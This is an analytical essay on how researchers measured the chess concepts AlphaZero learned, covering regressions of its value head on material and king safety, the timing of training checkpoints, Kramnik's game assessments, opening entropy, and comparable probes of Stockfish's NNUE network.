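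## Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from material, king safety and other concepts

A probe that recovers king safety from the activations leaves open whether king safety has anything to do with the network's verdict on a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in the opposite direction. They gave a simple model the human concepts and fitted it to the output of the value head, to see which concepts help to predict $v$ and how much weight each one gets. The model is

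$$\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}^0) = \tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0) + b\right)$$

where $\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0)$ is a list of concept values for the position $\mathbf{z}^0$, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per concept, and $b$ is a constant. The network's activations play no part in it. Researchers call a stand-in like this a surrogate model, and others have since built one for Stockfish's network. McGrath and colleagues fitted new weights at each checkpoint, which gives a history of what the evaluation tracked as training went on.

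### Fitting the model

The function tanh, which AlphaZero's value head also uses as its last step, turns any number into one between −1 and +1. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large ones close to −1 or +1. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2 (an invented figure), an extra pawn would raise the prediction for a level position from 0 to about 0.20, but if the player to move were already nine points ahead, it would raise the prediction only from 0.947 to 0.964.

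The researchers chose the weights that minimise the average absolute error over $N$ = 100,000 positions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}^0_n) - v(\mathbf{z}^0_n)\right|$$

They removed duplicate positions as they had for the probes, and kept another 30,000 positions for testing.

They rejected squared error, the more usual choice and the one they had used for the probes, because they found that it systematically underestimated the weights of the pieces. They don't explain why, but a small example shows one way it could happen. Suppose the mover has an extra knight in ten positions. In nine of them $v$ is 0.5. In the tenth the mover is about to lose a rook, and $v$ is −0.5. The model minimizes squared error by predicting the mean, 0.4, which requires a knight weight of 0.42, and absolute error by predicting the median, 0.5, which requires a weight of 0.55. Under squared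 error, then, one odd position cuts the knight's weight by almost a quarter. Positions like the tenth are bound to occur, since a piece count doesn't include pending captures.

Absolute error also has the drawback of giving less influence to exceptional positions, such as those where a player has made a sound sacrifice to attack the king. The fit therefore mostly describes how an extra knight changes $v$ in ordinary positions.

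The choice is also slightly circular. Saying that squared error underestimates the weights requires some idea of what they should be, and McGrath and colleagues don't say where theirs came from. If it came from the conventional piece values, the weights' agreement with those values is a little less impressive.

### The value head and the worth of a piece

The first fit used five numbers as concepts: the mover's pawns minus the opponent's, and the same difference for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers used only positions where at least one of these numbers was nonzero. If all five are zero, the model predicts $\tanh(b)$ whatever the piece weights are, so the position can't help determine those weights. The fit therefore doesn't show how the value head ranks the many positions in which both sides have the same number of each piece.

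McGrath and colleagues then divided each weight by the weight of a pawn. After 128,000 training steps, the results are close to the values that players commonly accept. The *PNAS* version reports averages over three training runs, with three samples from each, and adds 95% confidence intervals. Both versions show these values only in a graph.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, does give numbers, though for a different quantity. Its four authors, who include Kramnik, all later worked on the McGrath study. They trained AlphaZero from scratch under the standard rules of chess and under nine altered sets of rules to see how each change affected the game. Each network trained for a million steps with the same settings and then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. Because AlphaZero tends to repeat itself under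 fixed conditions, the researchers had it choose the first 20 half-moves of each game at random, favoring the moves its search had visited most.

They fitted the same kind of model, a tanh of weighted piece-count differences plus a constant, but to the final results of the games:

$$\ell(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,z)}\left[\left(z - \tanh(w^{\top}d)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $d$ contains the five differences and a 1 for the constant, and $z$ is the result of the game, as in AlphaZero's training. These values measure how much a piece helps a player win when AlphaZero plays both sides, whereas the McGrath fit measures how much the piece adds to the network's evaluation.

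| Rules (all values in pawns) | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess, conventional values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Standard chess, AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Castling forbidden | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Torpedo: pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns may also step one square sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

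The second row is very close to the first, even though this fit used squared error, so the agreement in the McGrath study is less likely to have come from the choice of loss.

The fit gives the bishop a higher value than the knight, as many strong players do. Part of the difference may come from the bishop pair. Human systems usually give a separate bonus for having two bishops, but a model that only counts pieces can include that bonus only in the value of each bishop.

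The rook's value of 5.63 is an outlier, since Tomašev and colleagues note that existing systems put it between 4.5 and 5.5. They also warn that AlphaZero's games run longer than human ones, so the sample probably contains more endgames, where rooks tend to be strongest. Noise could also contribute. The rook's value drops to 4.76 in a variant where stalemate counts as a win, although that rule doesn't directly affect how rooks move. The published table has no margins of error, so the second decimal place probably means very little, and even the first is doubtful for rooks.

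Every piece appears to lose value in Torpedo and Pawn-sideways, mostly because piece values are measured in pawns and the pawn is stronger under those rules. Measured against the queen, the knight's value hardly changes: it is worth 0.32 of a queen in standard chess, 0.32 in Torpedo and 0.30 in Pawn-sideways. The rook falls from 0.59 of a queen to about 0.50 in both variants, which looks like a real loss if its standard-chess value of 5.63 pawns is right.

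AlphaZero's play fits these piece values. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), a later article on the same experiments, reports that in Pawn-sideways chess AlphaZero often favours trading a knight or bishop for two pawns, which players would normally consider bad in standard chess. Tomašev and colleagues had no human games in these variants to compare with. The piece values must have come from the rules and AlphaZero's experience of playing by them, and there is no reason to think they come from anything else in standard chess.

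### A rook for a bishop and a pawn

Suppose White has given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, everything else is equal, and it is White's move. The piece-count differences are −1 for rooks, +1 for bishops and +1 for pawns, so with the values from AlphaZero's games the balance is

$$-5.63 + 3.33 + 1 = -1.30$$

If White gives up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, White is 1.30 pawns behind by AlphaZero's piece values for standard chess. By the conventional values, the deficit is one pawn. It is 0.75 pawns under a system by Kaufman, also quoted by Tomašev and colleagues, that values a bishop at 3.25 and a rook at 5. The deficit shrinks to 0.12 in Torpedo chess and 0.01 in Pawn-sideways chess, where the trade is practically even.

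To turn −1.30 into an evaluation we need to know how much a pawn weighs inside the tanh. Dividing by the pawn's weight removed that information from the published table, so the 0.2 used here is again only an illustration. With $b$ set to zero,

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(0.2 \times -1.30) = \tanh(-0.26) \approx -0.25$$

That is an expected score of about 37% for White, counting a loss as 0, a draw as ½ and a win as 1.

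Now suppose that White's compensation for the rook is that Black's king has lost its pawn shelter. The model adds a king-safety term inside the tanh. If that term is worth 1.30 pawns, the total is zero and so is the evaluation. If it is worth more, White is better. At 2.60 pawns, White is as far ahead as the piece count alone put White behind. Changing the invented scale of 0.2 would change how bad the sacrifice looks without compensation, but the break-even point would still be 1.30 pawns, because tanh is zero only at zero.

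This calculation takes its piece values from a model that had no king-safety term, so the rook's value of 5.63 already includes what a rook typically contributes to attack and defence. Adding a separate king-safety term counts some of that contribution twice. Avoiding this requires fitting material and king safety together, as McGrath and colleagues did in their second regression.

### Six Stockfish terms at once

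That regression used six of Stockfish 8's terms as inputs: material, imbalance, king safety, threats, mobility and space. Each was the difference between the two sides, adjusted for the phase of the game. McGrath and colleagues left out pawn structure, passed pawns and the terms for individual pieces, and gave no reason.

The regression divides each term by its standard deviation, since otherwise the size of a weight would depend on the term's units. This makes the weights depend on how much each term varies in the positions used. If material had a standard deviation of three pawns and king safety one of half a pawn, and each pawn's worth of either added 0.1 to the evaluation inside the tanh, the scaled weights would be 0.3 and 0.05. Material would get six times the weight because it varies six times as much, though the value head treats a pawn's worth of each identically. If the same network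 were run on a collection of wild attacking games, king safety would vary more and its weight would go up. A small weight for king safety is therefore compatible with a network that reacts strongly to the few kings in real trouble.

The preprint and the *PNAS* version describe the history of the weights somewhat differently:

| Term | Preprint | *PNAS* version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Counts from 16,000 steps | Distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps |
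| King safety, threats, mobility | Count from 32,000 steps | Distinguishable from zero only past 8,000 steps, and substantial from 32,000 |
| Space | Low weight, and late | Distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Slightly negative, negligible | Very small at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

Most of the disagreement between the versions comes from the standard used to decide when a weight counts. In *PNAS*, McGrath and colleagues report when a weight becomes statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen long before it is large enough to matter. The results for space are harder to reconcile, because space comes late in one version and joint first in the other. Both results would fit a weight that was tiny but consistent early on and grew much later. Neither version discusses the discrepancy, however, so conclusions should not rely much on when space appears.

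The order of the other terms is the same in all versions. Material comes first, and king safety, threats and mobility gain noticeable weight at about the time probes start to predict them well. Stockfish's imbalance term contributes almost nothing.

Neither the preprint nor the main *PNAS* text reports how well the model predicts $v$, either from these six terms or from the piece counts. The preprint mentions the 30,000 test positions but gives no test error or $r^2$. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because a model can have stable, sensible-looking weights and still miss most of what the value head does. The size of the weights doesn't show how well the model predicts $v$ either. If $v$ had a standard deviation of 0.5 and king safety were independent of the other terms, a scaled weight of 0.05 would account for roughly 1% of the variation in $v$. Comparing the model's error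 with and without king safety would have shown much more about that concept than its weight does.

### Weights that move between concepts

Stockfish's terms overlap, partly because of how they are defined. An extra rook raises the material score, but it also attacks squares, which raises mobility, and it may threaten a piece or bear on the squares around the enemy king. The weight on material in the six-term model therefore reflects how much $v$ rises for the rare extra rook that adds no mobility, threats or attack on the king.

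ChessBase, whose database supplied the human games, wrote in its account of the preprint that material matters most early in training, then becomes less important as king safety and other subtle concepts matter more. It compared this to how people learn chess, counting pieces first and learning the rest later.

Material may have come to matter less to the network's evaluation, but a falling weight on material doesn't prove it. Suppose an extra rook typically adds one standard deviation of material and half a standard deviation of mobility. Early in training the weights are 0.4 for material and 0 for mobility, so the rook adds 0.4 inside the tanh. Later the weights are 0.3 and 0.2, so the rook adds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The weight on material has dropped by a quarter, but the rook is worth the same as before. The value head now distinguishes an active rook from a passive one, which chess players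 would call a better understanding of material.

The imbalance term, which has a tiny negative weight in the preprint, is similarly hard to interpret. Stockfish's imbalance and material terms both depend on the numbers of pieces, although the material term also includes adjustments for the position. If the material term slightly overvalued some combination of pieces relative to AlphaZero's evaluation, the fit could correct for that with a negative weight on imbalance. The weight therefore isn't strong evidence that AlphaZero evaluates the bishop pair as a disadvantage, even though Stockfish rewards the pair under imbalance.

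A concept can also get weight in the regression because it correlates with something the regression omits. Suppose the value head's output depends on some unnamed measure of attacking chances, which has a correlation of 0.6 with Stockfish's king-safety score. If that measure contributes 0.3 per standard deviation and nothing else affects the output, a regression on king safety alone gives king safety a weight of 0.18 per standard deviation, even though the network doesn't use Stockfish's formula. The regression leaves out passed pawns and pawn structure, so the weights of the remaining terms could partly reflect those too.

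It is also hard to separate the effects of closely correlated concepts. If king safety and threats had a correlation of 0.9, a model that gave them weights of 0.2 and 0 would make nearly the same predictions as one that gave them 0.1 each. Before the tanh is applied, the two models' outputs would typically differ by about 0.045. With 100,000 positions, chance alone would seldom confuse the two, but the model only approximates a deep network, and a small systematic misfit can shift weight from one concept to the other. Confidence intervals across training runs don't reveal this, because the same misfit could occur in every run. Neither version of the paper reports the correlations between the six terms in its main text, so readers can't judge how severe the problem is.

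The concepts are hard to separate because the rules of chess often prevent changing one without changing another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. The opponent can capture the queen, but moving it out of the line of attack would illegally leave the king in check.

### Any good predictor would track material

The second objection would stand even if the concepts were independent. A table listing every chess position with its correct result (win, draw or loss) would contain no piece values and compute nothing. Yet the piece-count model, fitted to that table, would still value queens above rooks and rooks above knights, because the side with more material usually wins. The regression picks up a relationship between material and results that would appear in any accurate source of results.

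Tomašev and colleagues come close to demonstrating this. They recovered near-conventional piece values from the results of games, without using the value head's output. McGrath and colleagues found similar values in the output of AlphaZero's value head, which was trained to predict results. We would expect this second finding if the training worked, so it is good evidence that the value head predicts results well but weak evidence about how it does so.

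Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, treats the recovery of the 9-5-3-3-1 values as one sign that AlphaZero learned human-like abstractions. The post relates the study to the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The piece values are weaker evidence for this than Mini suggests, because the imaginary table would produce them too. The probes are better evidence because they at least examine the network's internals. Mini also writes as if piece counts and king safety were inputs to one model, but the piece values came from a fit on piece counts alone.

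McGrath and colleagues do not report fitting the six-term model to the actual results of the same games, which would have been a useful comparison. If king safety had the same relative weight in that fit as in the fit to $v$, the weight would reflect chess in general, while a clear difference would reflect something specific to AlphaZero.

### Why the order still counts

Both objections apply less to the order in which the weights appear than to their final sizes. McGrath and colleagues used the same concepts at every checkpoint, so material and mobility overlapped as much at 2,000 steps as at a million. This overlap can distort every set of weights, but it can't by itself make material appear before king safety, so something in the value head must have changed between those points. The imaginary table can't explain the order either, because a perfect predictor would show all its weights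 at once.

The absolute size of a weight should be compared across checkpoints with care, because all the weights can rise together when the value head's predictions become more confident and its outputs move away from zero. A change in the ratio between two weights is safer to interpret. An example is when material has a clear weight and king safety has almost none, and later both have a clear weight.

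The regression therefore shows that the evaluation first followed material, and later also followed differences that Stockfish scores as king safety, threats and mobility. The weights in *PNAS* are averages over three separate training runs, so this order is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Kramnik also put material before king safety when he compared games between checkpoints, before he had seen these results.

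Why material came first is less certain. It may be easier to compute than king safety, or king safety may have begun to predict results only later. AlphaZero's first self-play games were random, and even in random games an extra queen probably raises the chance of giving checkmate by accident. An exposed king matters much less when the opponent doesn't know how to attack it. Training a fresh network on AlphaZero's late, strong games from the start could help separate the two explanations. If the network still learned king safety later than material, the difficulty of computing it would be the likelier cause.

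The step numbers are specific to this training set-up. Every 1,000 steps, McGrath and colleagues replaced the network that generated the games, and they note that replacing it more or less often would change when familiar openings emerge. It would presumably also change when material begins to matter (16,000 steps here) and when king safety does (32,000).

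## How AlphaZero's play changed during training

If AlphaZero's evaluation depended on material first and king safety later, its games should have changed in the same order. To check, McGrath and colleagues had copies of AlphaZero from different points in training play each other, and asked their co-author Kramnik how the weaker copies played differently from the stronger ones. They also tracked which openings the network chose.

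### What Kramnik saw in the games

The four checkpoints came from a single training run. Each one played the next, and Kramnik received 100 random games from each pairing.

| Pairing (training steps) | Wins for the later version | Draws | Losses | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Judging material |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 79 | 20 | 1 | King safety in imbalanced positions |
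| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52 | 20 (as printed) | 8 | Which attacks succeed |

The last row adds up to only 80 games. If there were 100 games and the wins and losses are right, there must have been 40 draws.

Kramnik found the first pairing, between the versions at 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, the easiest to explain. The earlier version valued pieces crudely and misjudged material in complicated positions, so it entered exchanges that lost material. The later version evaluated material well and exploited these mistakes.

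That version underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the 64,000-step version and overestimated its own. Kramnik also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect. King safety was again a difference between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less of a difference between these two versions in positional play and endgames.

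According to Kramnik, the 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's. The six-term regression can't capture this pattern because it has one weight for the difference in king safety between the two sides, so it treats both kings alike. A player that only gave king safety too little weight would underestimate every attack, including its own. Kramnik's account suggests that the network had to learn which attacks work, as well as how much an exposed king matters in general.

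Kramnik gave his assessment before he saw the study's other results, so the timing of the regression weights can't have influenced him. But he is an author of the paper, and McGrath and colleagues report no second expert's assessment. A grandmaster explaining a hundred lost games also has a lot of room for interpretation, because he can attribute a successful attack to poor king safety, a missed tactic or a bad opening, and all three may be true. A better test would be to give unlabelled games to several grandmasters who had no part in the study and measure how often they agree.

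### Tactical and positional openings

The preprint also reports matches between these checkpoints from chosen starting positions. The researchers picked 10 tactical openings, which tend to lead to direct attacks and forcing moves, and 10 positional ones, where play is slower. They ran 1,000 games for each set and converted the results to Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A difference of $d$ Elo points corresponds to an expected score of

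$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

for the stronger player, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Match | Openings | Elo difference | Expected score of the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Tactical | 365 | 89.1% |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Positional | 343 | 87.8% |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 152 | 70.6% |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 123 | 67.0% |

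These figures agree well with Kramnik's games. A result of 79 wins, 20 draws and 1 loss is a score of 89%, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 363 Elo points. With 40 draws, the last pairing has a score of 72%, or a difference of 164 points. The printed figures would give about 215, so the misprint is probably in the number of draws.

In both matches, the later version had a larger advantage from the tactical openings. This might suggest that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, but first we need to know how much of the difference could be due to chance.

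Suppose the 64,000-step version won 79% of its games, drew 20% and lost 1%, as it did in Kramnik's sample. The variance of a single game's score is then

$$0.79 \times 1^2 + 0.20 \times 0.5^2 - 0.89^2 \approx 0.048$$

Over 1,000 games, the standard error of the average score is $\sqrt{0.048/1000}$, or 0.7 percentage points, which is about 12 Elo points at this level. The difference between two such matches has a standard error of about 17 Elo points, so the gap of 22 (365 minus 343) could easily be chance.

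The second gap, 29 points, looks more solid. Calculated from Kramnik's results with 40 draws, its standard error is about 12, so the gap is roughly two and a half standard errors. But this calculation treats all 1,000 games as independent, although they came from only ten openings. If the later version's true advantage varied between openings with a standard deviation of 40 Elo points (a guess), the standard error would rise to about 21. The gap would then be only about 1.4 standard errors, and a different choice of ten openings might have removed it.

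Playing more games also wouldn't correct for some openings producing more draws than others. If positional openings lead to more draws between any two players, the stronger player will win fewer games from them, and the Elo difference will shrink even if that player's positional skill improved just as much. Matches between equal players from the same openings would show how often each set leads to draws.

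If both gaps are real, the matches suggest at most that AlphaZero improved more in tactical positions throughout this period, which fits Kramnik's remark about the last pairing. They don't show that it learned tactics first. If it had, tactical openings should have shown the larger advantage early on, with positional openings catching up or overtaking them later. Tactical openings showed the larger advantage both times, and the gap grew slightly.

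### Standard openings appear within 35,000 steps

The opening gives a more continuous record of how play changed, because every game starts from the same position and the policy head assigns a probability to every first move. McGrath and colleagues read these probabilities from the network without running a search.

For the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all 20 legal first moves roughly equal probabilities. Then it quickly adopted the two that people play most, advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4) or the queen's pawn two squares (1. d4). The rise of 1. e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training.

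Black's replies changed at the same time. Most human players answer 1. e4 with c5, c6, e5 or e6. The untrained network gave these four moves a combined probability of 20%, as expected for 4 of 20 legal moves. By 60,000 training steps, it gave them about 80%. After 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favoured 2. d4 as well as 2. Nf3, but the probability of 2. d4 then fell almost as fast as it had risen. Opening play continued to change after 60,000 steps, but much more gradually.

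McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings only once it had learned the right concepts. They report that it did most of its learning about material between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and that it began to use mobility in its evaluation over the same period. ChessBase likewise calls the period around 32,000 steps critical.

This is plausible because AlphaZero's policy head learns from a search that relies on the value head. No sensible first move loses a piece, so a value head that measured only material would rate nearly all of them the same, and the policy head would have little to learn. Once the value head also measured mobility, 1. e4 would score higher than an edge-pawn move because it opens lines for a bishop and the queen.

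The only evidence that learning new concepts changed AlphaZero's openings is that the two happened at about the same time. Many concepts became readable in the network at around 32,000 training steps, so the timing can't show which of them changed the openings. King safety is one candidate, since good openings usually prepare for castling, but nothing in the opening data favors it over the other concepts.

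### People added first moves while AlphaZero dropped them

AlphaZero began with every first move and discarded most of them during training, whereas the range of first moves in recorded human chess widened over time. Kapishnikov, one of the study's lead authors, told ChessBase that everyone seemed to play 1. e4 in the 1500s and that other first moves became credible over the following centuries.

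McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of first move $i$. The entropy is 0 bits if one move is certain and $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, if all 20 are equally likely. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to a choice among $2^H$ equally likely moves.

| Player and period | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
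|---|---|---|
| People, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| People, top level, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first move but still ended up with more variety than top human players. Part of the contrast comes from differences in the records. AlphaZero's record starts with random play, whereas the surviving human games come mostly from fairly expert players who already had opinions about the first move. The human figures also describe a population of players, while AlphaZero's describe a single network's move probabilities, averaged over several training runs. McGrath and colleagues raise similar points and say the reason for the difference is unclear.

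"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" warns against reading much into the trained network's preference for 1. d4, because self-play games are quick and include randomness to encourage exploration.

Separate training runs can even disagree about good moves. The Ruy Lopez is an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, and two of Black's main replies are the Berlin defence, 3... Nf6, and the older 3... a6. Many players now consider them equally good. After a million steps, four AlphaZero networks trained from different random parameters gave them these probabilities:

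| Training run | Berlin defence (3... Nf6) | Older reply (3... a6) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two of the four networks strongly prefer one reply, and the other two strongly prefer the other. Self-play could produce this split from a very small initial difference. A network that slightly prefers the Berlin defence would play more games with it, learn to handle the resulting positions better, and so come to prefer it more strongly.

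In the best-known line of the Berlin, Black loses the right to castle, but the queens leave the board, so the king in the centre is in much less danger. If the replies are about equally good, a tiny difference in any part of the evaluation could decide between them, so the split between the two pairs of networks does not necessarily mean that they evaluate king safety differently. The split mainly shows that findings about AlphaZero's opening choices should be based on several training runs, and Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints used only one.

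### The finished engine against Stockfish

AlphaZero's reputation for attacking play comes from its matches with Stockfish. In the first match, in 2017, it won 28 games and drew 72, with one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the fixed time per move and the small memory setting had weakened his program. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match under conditions closer to those of an engine championship, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57.5%, a lead of about 52 Elo points, which is much smaller than the gaps between its own early checkpoints.

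Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's games, was struck by how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power" (DeepMind, 2018). DeepMind also writes that AlphaZero seems to value material less, and will give some up early for long-term gains. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan devote several chapters to its attacks on the king, including pushing an edge pawn far up the board and making sacrifices that gain time or damage the king's defences.

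Placing "less value on material" can be consistent with the piece values fitted to AlphaZero's own games, which are close to the conventional ones. A player can value a rook at five pawns and still give it up if the resulting attack is worth six pawns.

The published games are also a selection. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the 2017 paper came with 10 of the 100 games from its match, and the 2018 paper with about 200 games from its matches. All ten games from 2017 were AlphaZero wins, although nearly three quarters of the games in that match were draws, so spectacular sacrifices may be less typical of AlphaZero than those ten games suggest.

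### A queen shut in beside its king

In one of the ten games, a Queen's Indian Defence, AlphaZero played White and gave up a lot of material before it benefited from the sacrifices.

| Move | What happened | White's material balance, conventional values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Black takes a pawn that AlphaZero has left on d5 | −1 |
| 44 | Black's queen takes a second pawn, on e5 | −2 |
| 47 | AlphaZero gives up a rook for a knight | −4 |
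| 56–57 | Black gives up the queen for a rook | +2 |

AlphaZero was a pawn down for 36 moves. During that time it placed a rook on f6, deep in Black's half, and traded off the bishop that guarded the dark squares around Black's king. It then pushed its edge pawn to h6, in front of the king's position.

After taking the second pawn, Black's queen came under attack and retreated to h8, the corner square next to its own king. AlphaZero gave up a rook for Black's last knight and put its other rook back on f6. The queen could now only move to g7, where the pawn on h6 would capture it, or take the rook on f6, where White's queen would recapture. The king couldn't move at all. By move 54 Black's five remaining pawns were blocked too, so Black could only move the rooks or lose the queen. Two moves later Black gave up the queen, and AlphaZero won on move 60.

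At its lowest point, White had a bishop against a rook and was two pawns down. With the piece values from AlphaZero's games, the balance was

$$-5.63 + 3.33 - 2 = -4.30$$

so its other advantages had to be worth more than 4.30 pawns for the position to favour White.

King safety was part of that compensation, but it is hard to say how large a part. Black's king had three pawns near it, on f7, g6 and h7, and never came under a mating attack. The material count included nine points for Black's queen even though it had no safe move, a weakness that a chess engine might score under mobility. A human commentator can describe the game as an attack on the king, a trapped queen or a fight for the dark squares. Schut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that people who extract patterns from AlphaZero's games look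 at them through human concepts, which limits what they can find.

### Why style cannot locate a concept

AlphaZero chose these moves with its network and its search together. At 80,000 positions a second, one minute of thought covers about 4.8 million positions, so a sacrifice can have quite different origins:

- The value head may rate the position after the sacrifice highly straight away, because it has learned that such kings are in danger.
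- The policy head may have learned that such sacrifices are worth trying, and the search then finds that this one works.
- The search may find a forced line that wins the material back. A value head that did nothing except count pieces would then be enough.

All three would lead to the same move. One could start to distinguish them by running the network alone on the position after a sacrifice. If $v$ already favoured the attacker, the judgement would be in the network. If $v$ favoured the defender and the evaluation changed only after thousands of simulations, the judgement would come mostly from the search.

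The matches between checkpoints are more informative here than the games against Stockfish because, if both versions searched equally long, any difference between them must come from the network. Kramnik's account of the 32,000- and 64,000-step versions therefore describes a change in the network, although it can't show which part changed. The value head may have become better at judging attacks, or the policy head may have become better at directing the search to the critical attacking and defensive moves. In the second case, AlphaZero would appear to understand king safety better even if its evaluation of exposed kings had stayed the same.

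Swapping outputs between the two networks would help to separate these explanations. One search could use move probabilities from the 32,000-step network and evaluations from the 64,000-step network, and a second search could do the reverse. If the first defended its king much better than the second, the improvement would come mainly from the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues report no such experiment.

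## The same tests on other engines and another game

Researchers outside DeepMind have repeated the probes and regressions on networks they could download or train themselves. Their results help show whether the AlphaZero findings are specific to AlphaZero.

### Stockfish's network and its hand-written evaluation

From 2020 to 2023, Stockfish contained both an NNUE network and the old hand-written evaluation, so anyone could score the same position with each. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with version 14.1 on 100,000 positions in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). The positions came from a data set that Leela generated and NNUE's developers list for training, so the network may have trained on some of them.

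Pálsson and Björnsson first fitted piece values to both evaluations, and the results were close to the conventional 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1. The hand-written evaluation's values were slightly higher, especially for the queen, and the network's were slightly lower. In both, the other pieces lose value relative to the pawn as the game goes on. Fitting with squared error gave slightly lower piece values than fitting with absolute error, as McGrath and colleagues had found, but both fits stayed near the conventional values.

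A second regression predicted the network's score from all 13 terms of the hand-written evaluation:

$$\hat{f}(s) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{13} w_i\, c_i(s)$$

Here $c_i(s)$ is the value of term $i$ in position $s$. If every weight is 1 and $b$ is 0, the formula gives the hand-written score exactly. Even with the weights that best fit the network's score, the formula explained less than half of the variation in that score. The fitted weights were furthest below 1 for king safety, space and "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win despite extra material.

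### Dividing the credit between overlapping terms

Regression weights are a poor guide to importance when the terms overlap, as material and mobility do. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore also estimated Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here the joint result is the regression's $r^2$ and the contributors are the terms.

In an invented example with two terms, material alone gives an $r^2$ of 0.50, king safety alone gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.60. Material adds 0.50 if it enters the regression first and 0.40 if it enters after king safety, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. King safety adds 0.20 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.60, the $r^2$ for both terms together.

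With $n$ terms, the average runs over every possible order $\pi$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[r^2\left(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\right) - r^2\left(P_i^{\pi}\right)\right]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of terms that come before $i$ in that order. Thirteen terms have about 6.2 billion orders, so the researchers estimated the values by sampling.

| Term | Shapley value for the network | Shapley value for the hand-written evaluation |
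|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| The other six terms together | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The right-hand column is useful for comparison because we know how the hand-written evaluation works. That evaluation includes king safety at full weight, yet king safety's Shapley value is only 0.086. One reason is that $r^2$ depends on squared differences, so a position where one side is nine pawns ahead counts as much as 81 positions where the difference is one pawn. A term can therefore have a small Shapley value and still often decide close positions. The fall from 0.086 to 0.019 is more informative than the low value itself.

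Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the hand-written evaluation does. I doubt the table supports this, because the 13 terms explain less of the network's score overall, and material's share of what they do explain is almost unchanged (55% against 57%). King safety's share still drops, from 8.6% to 2.5%.

The totals also disagree. Shapley values should add up to the $r^2$ of the full regression, but 0.749 is well above the "less than 50%" in the text. The two figures may come from different fits. King safety is lower in the network by both the regression weights and the Shapley values, so that result looks more reliable than either total.

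### A better king-safety score, or none?

Low agreement with Stockfish's king-safety formula could mean that the network evaluates kings differently, or that it hardly evaluates them at all.

The probes don't settle this. Pálsson and Björnsson used ridge regression, which discourages large weights without forcing most of them to zero, so they avoided the false negatives that sparse probes can produce. They probed only the network's input and first hidden layer, because the network then splits into eight branches for different numbers of pieces. Material was easy to read at every stage of the game. King safety and threats generally were not, though they were easier to read early in the game and near the end.

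The probe's accuracy rose for every term after the first layer. It more than quadrupled for "winnable" but hardly changed for space. The researchers take the general rise as a sign that the network learns to represent these concepts, but part of it may have a more mundane cause. A linear layer only computes weighted sums of the input, and a weighted sum of those is still a weighted sum of the input. The gain must therefore come either from the clipping step that follows or from the probe working better with a more compact set of numbers.

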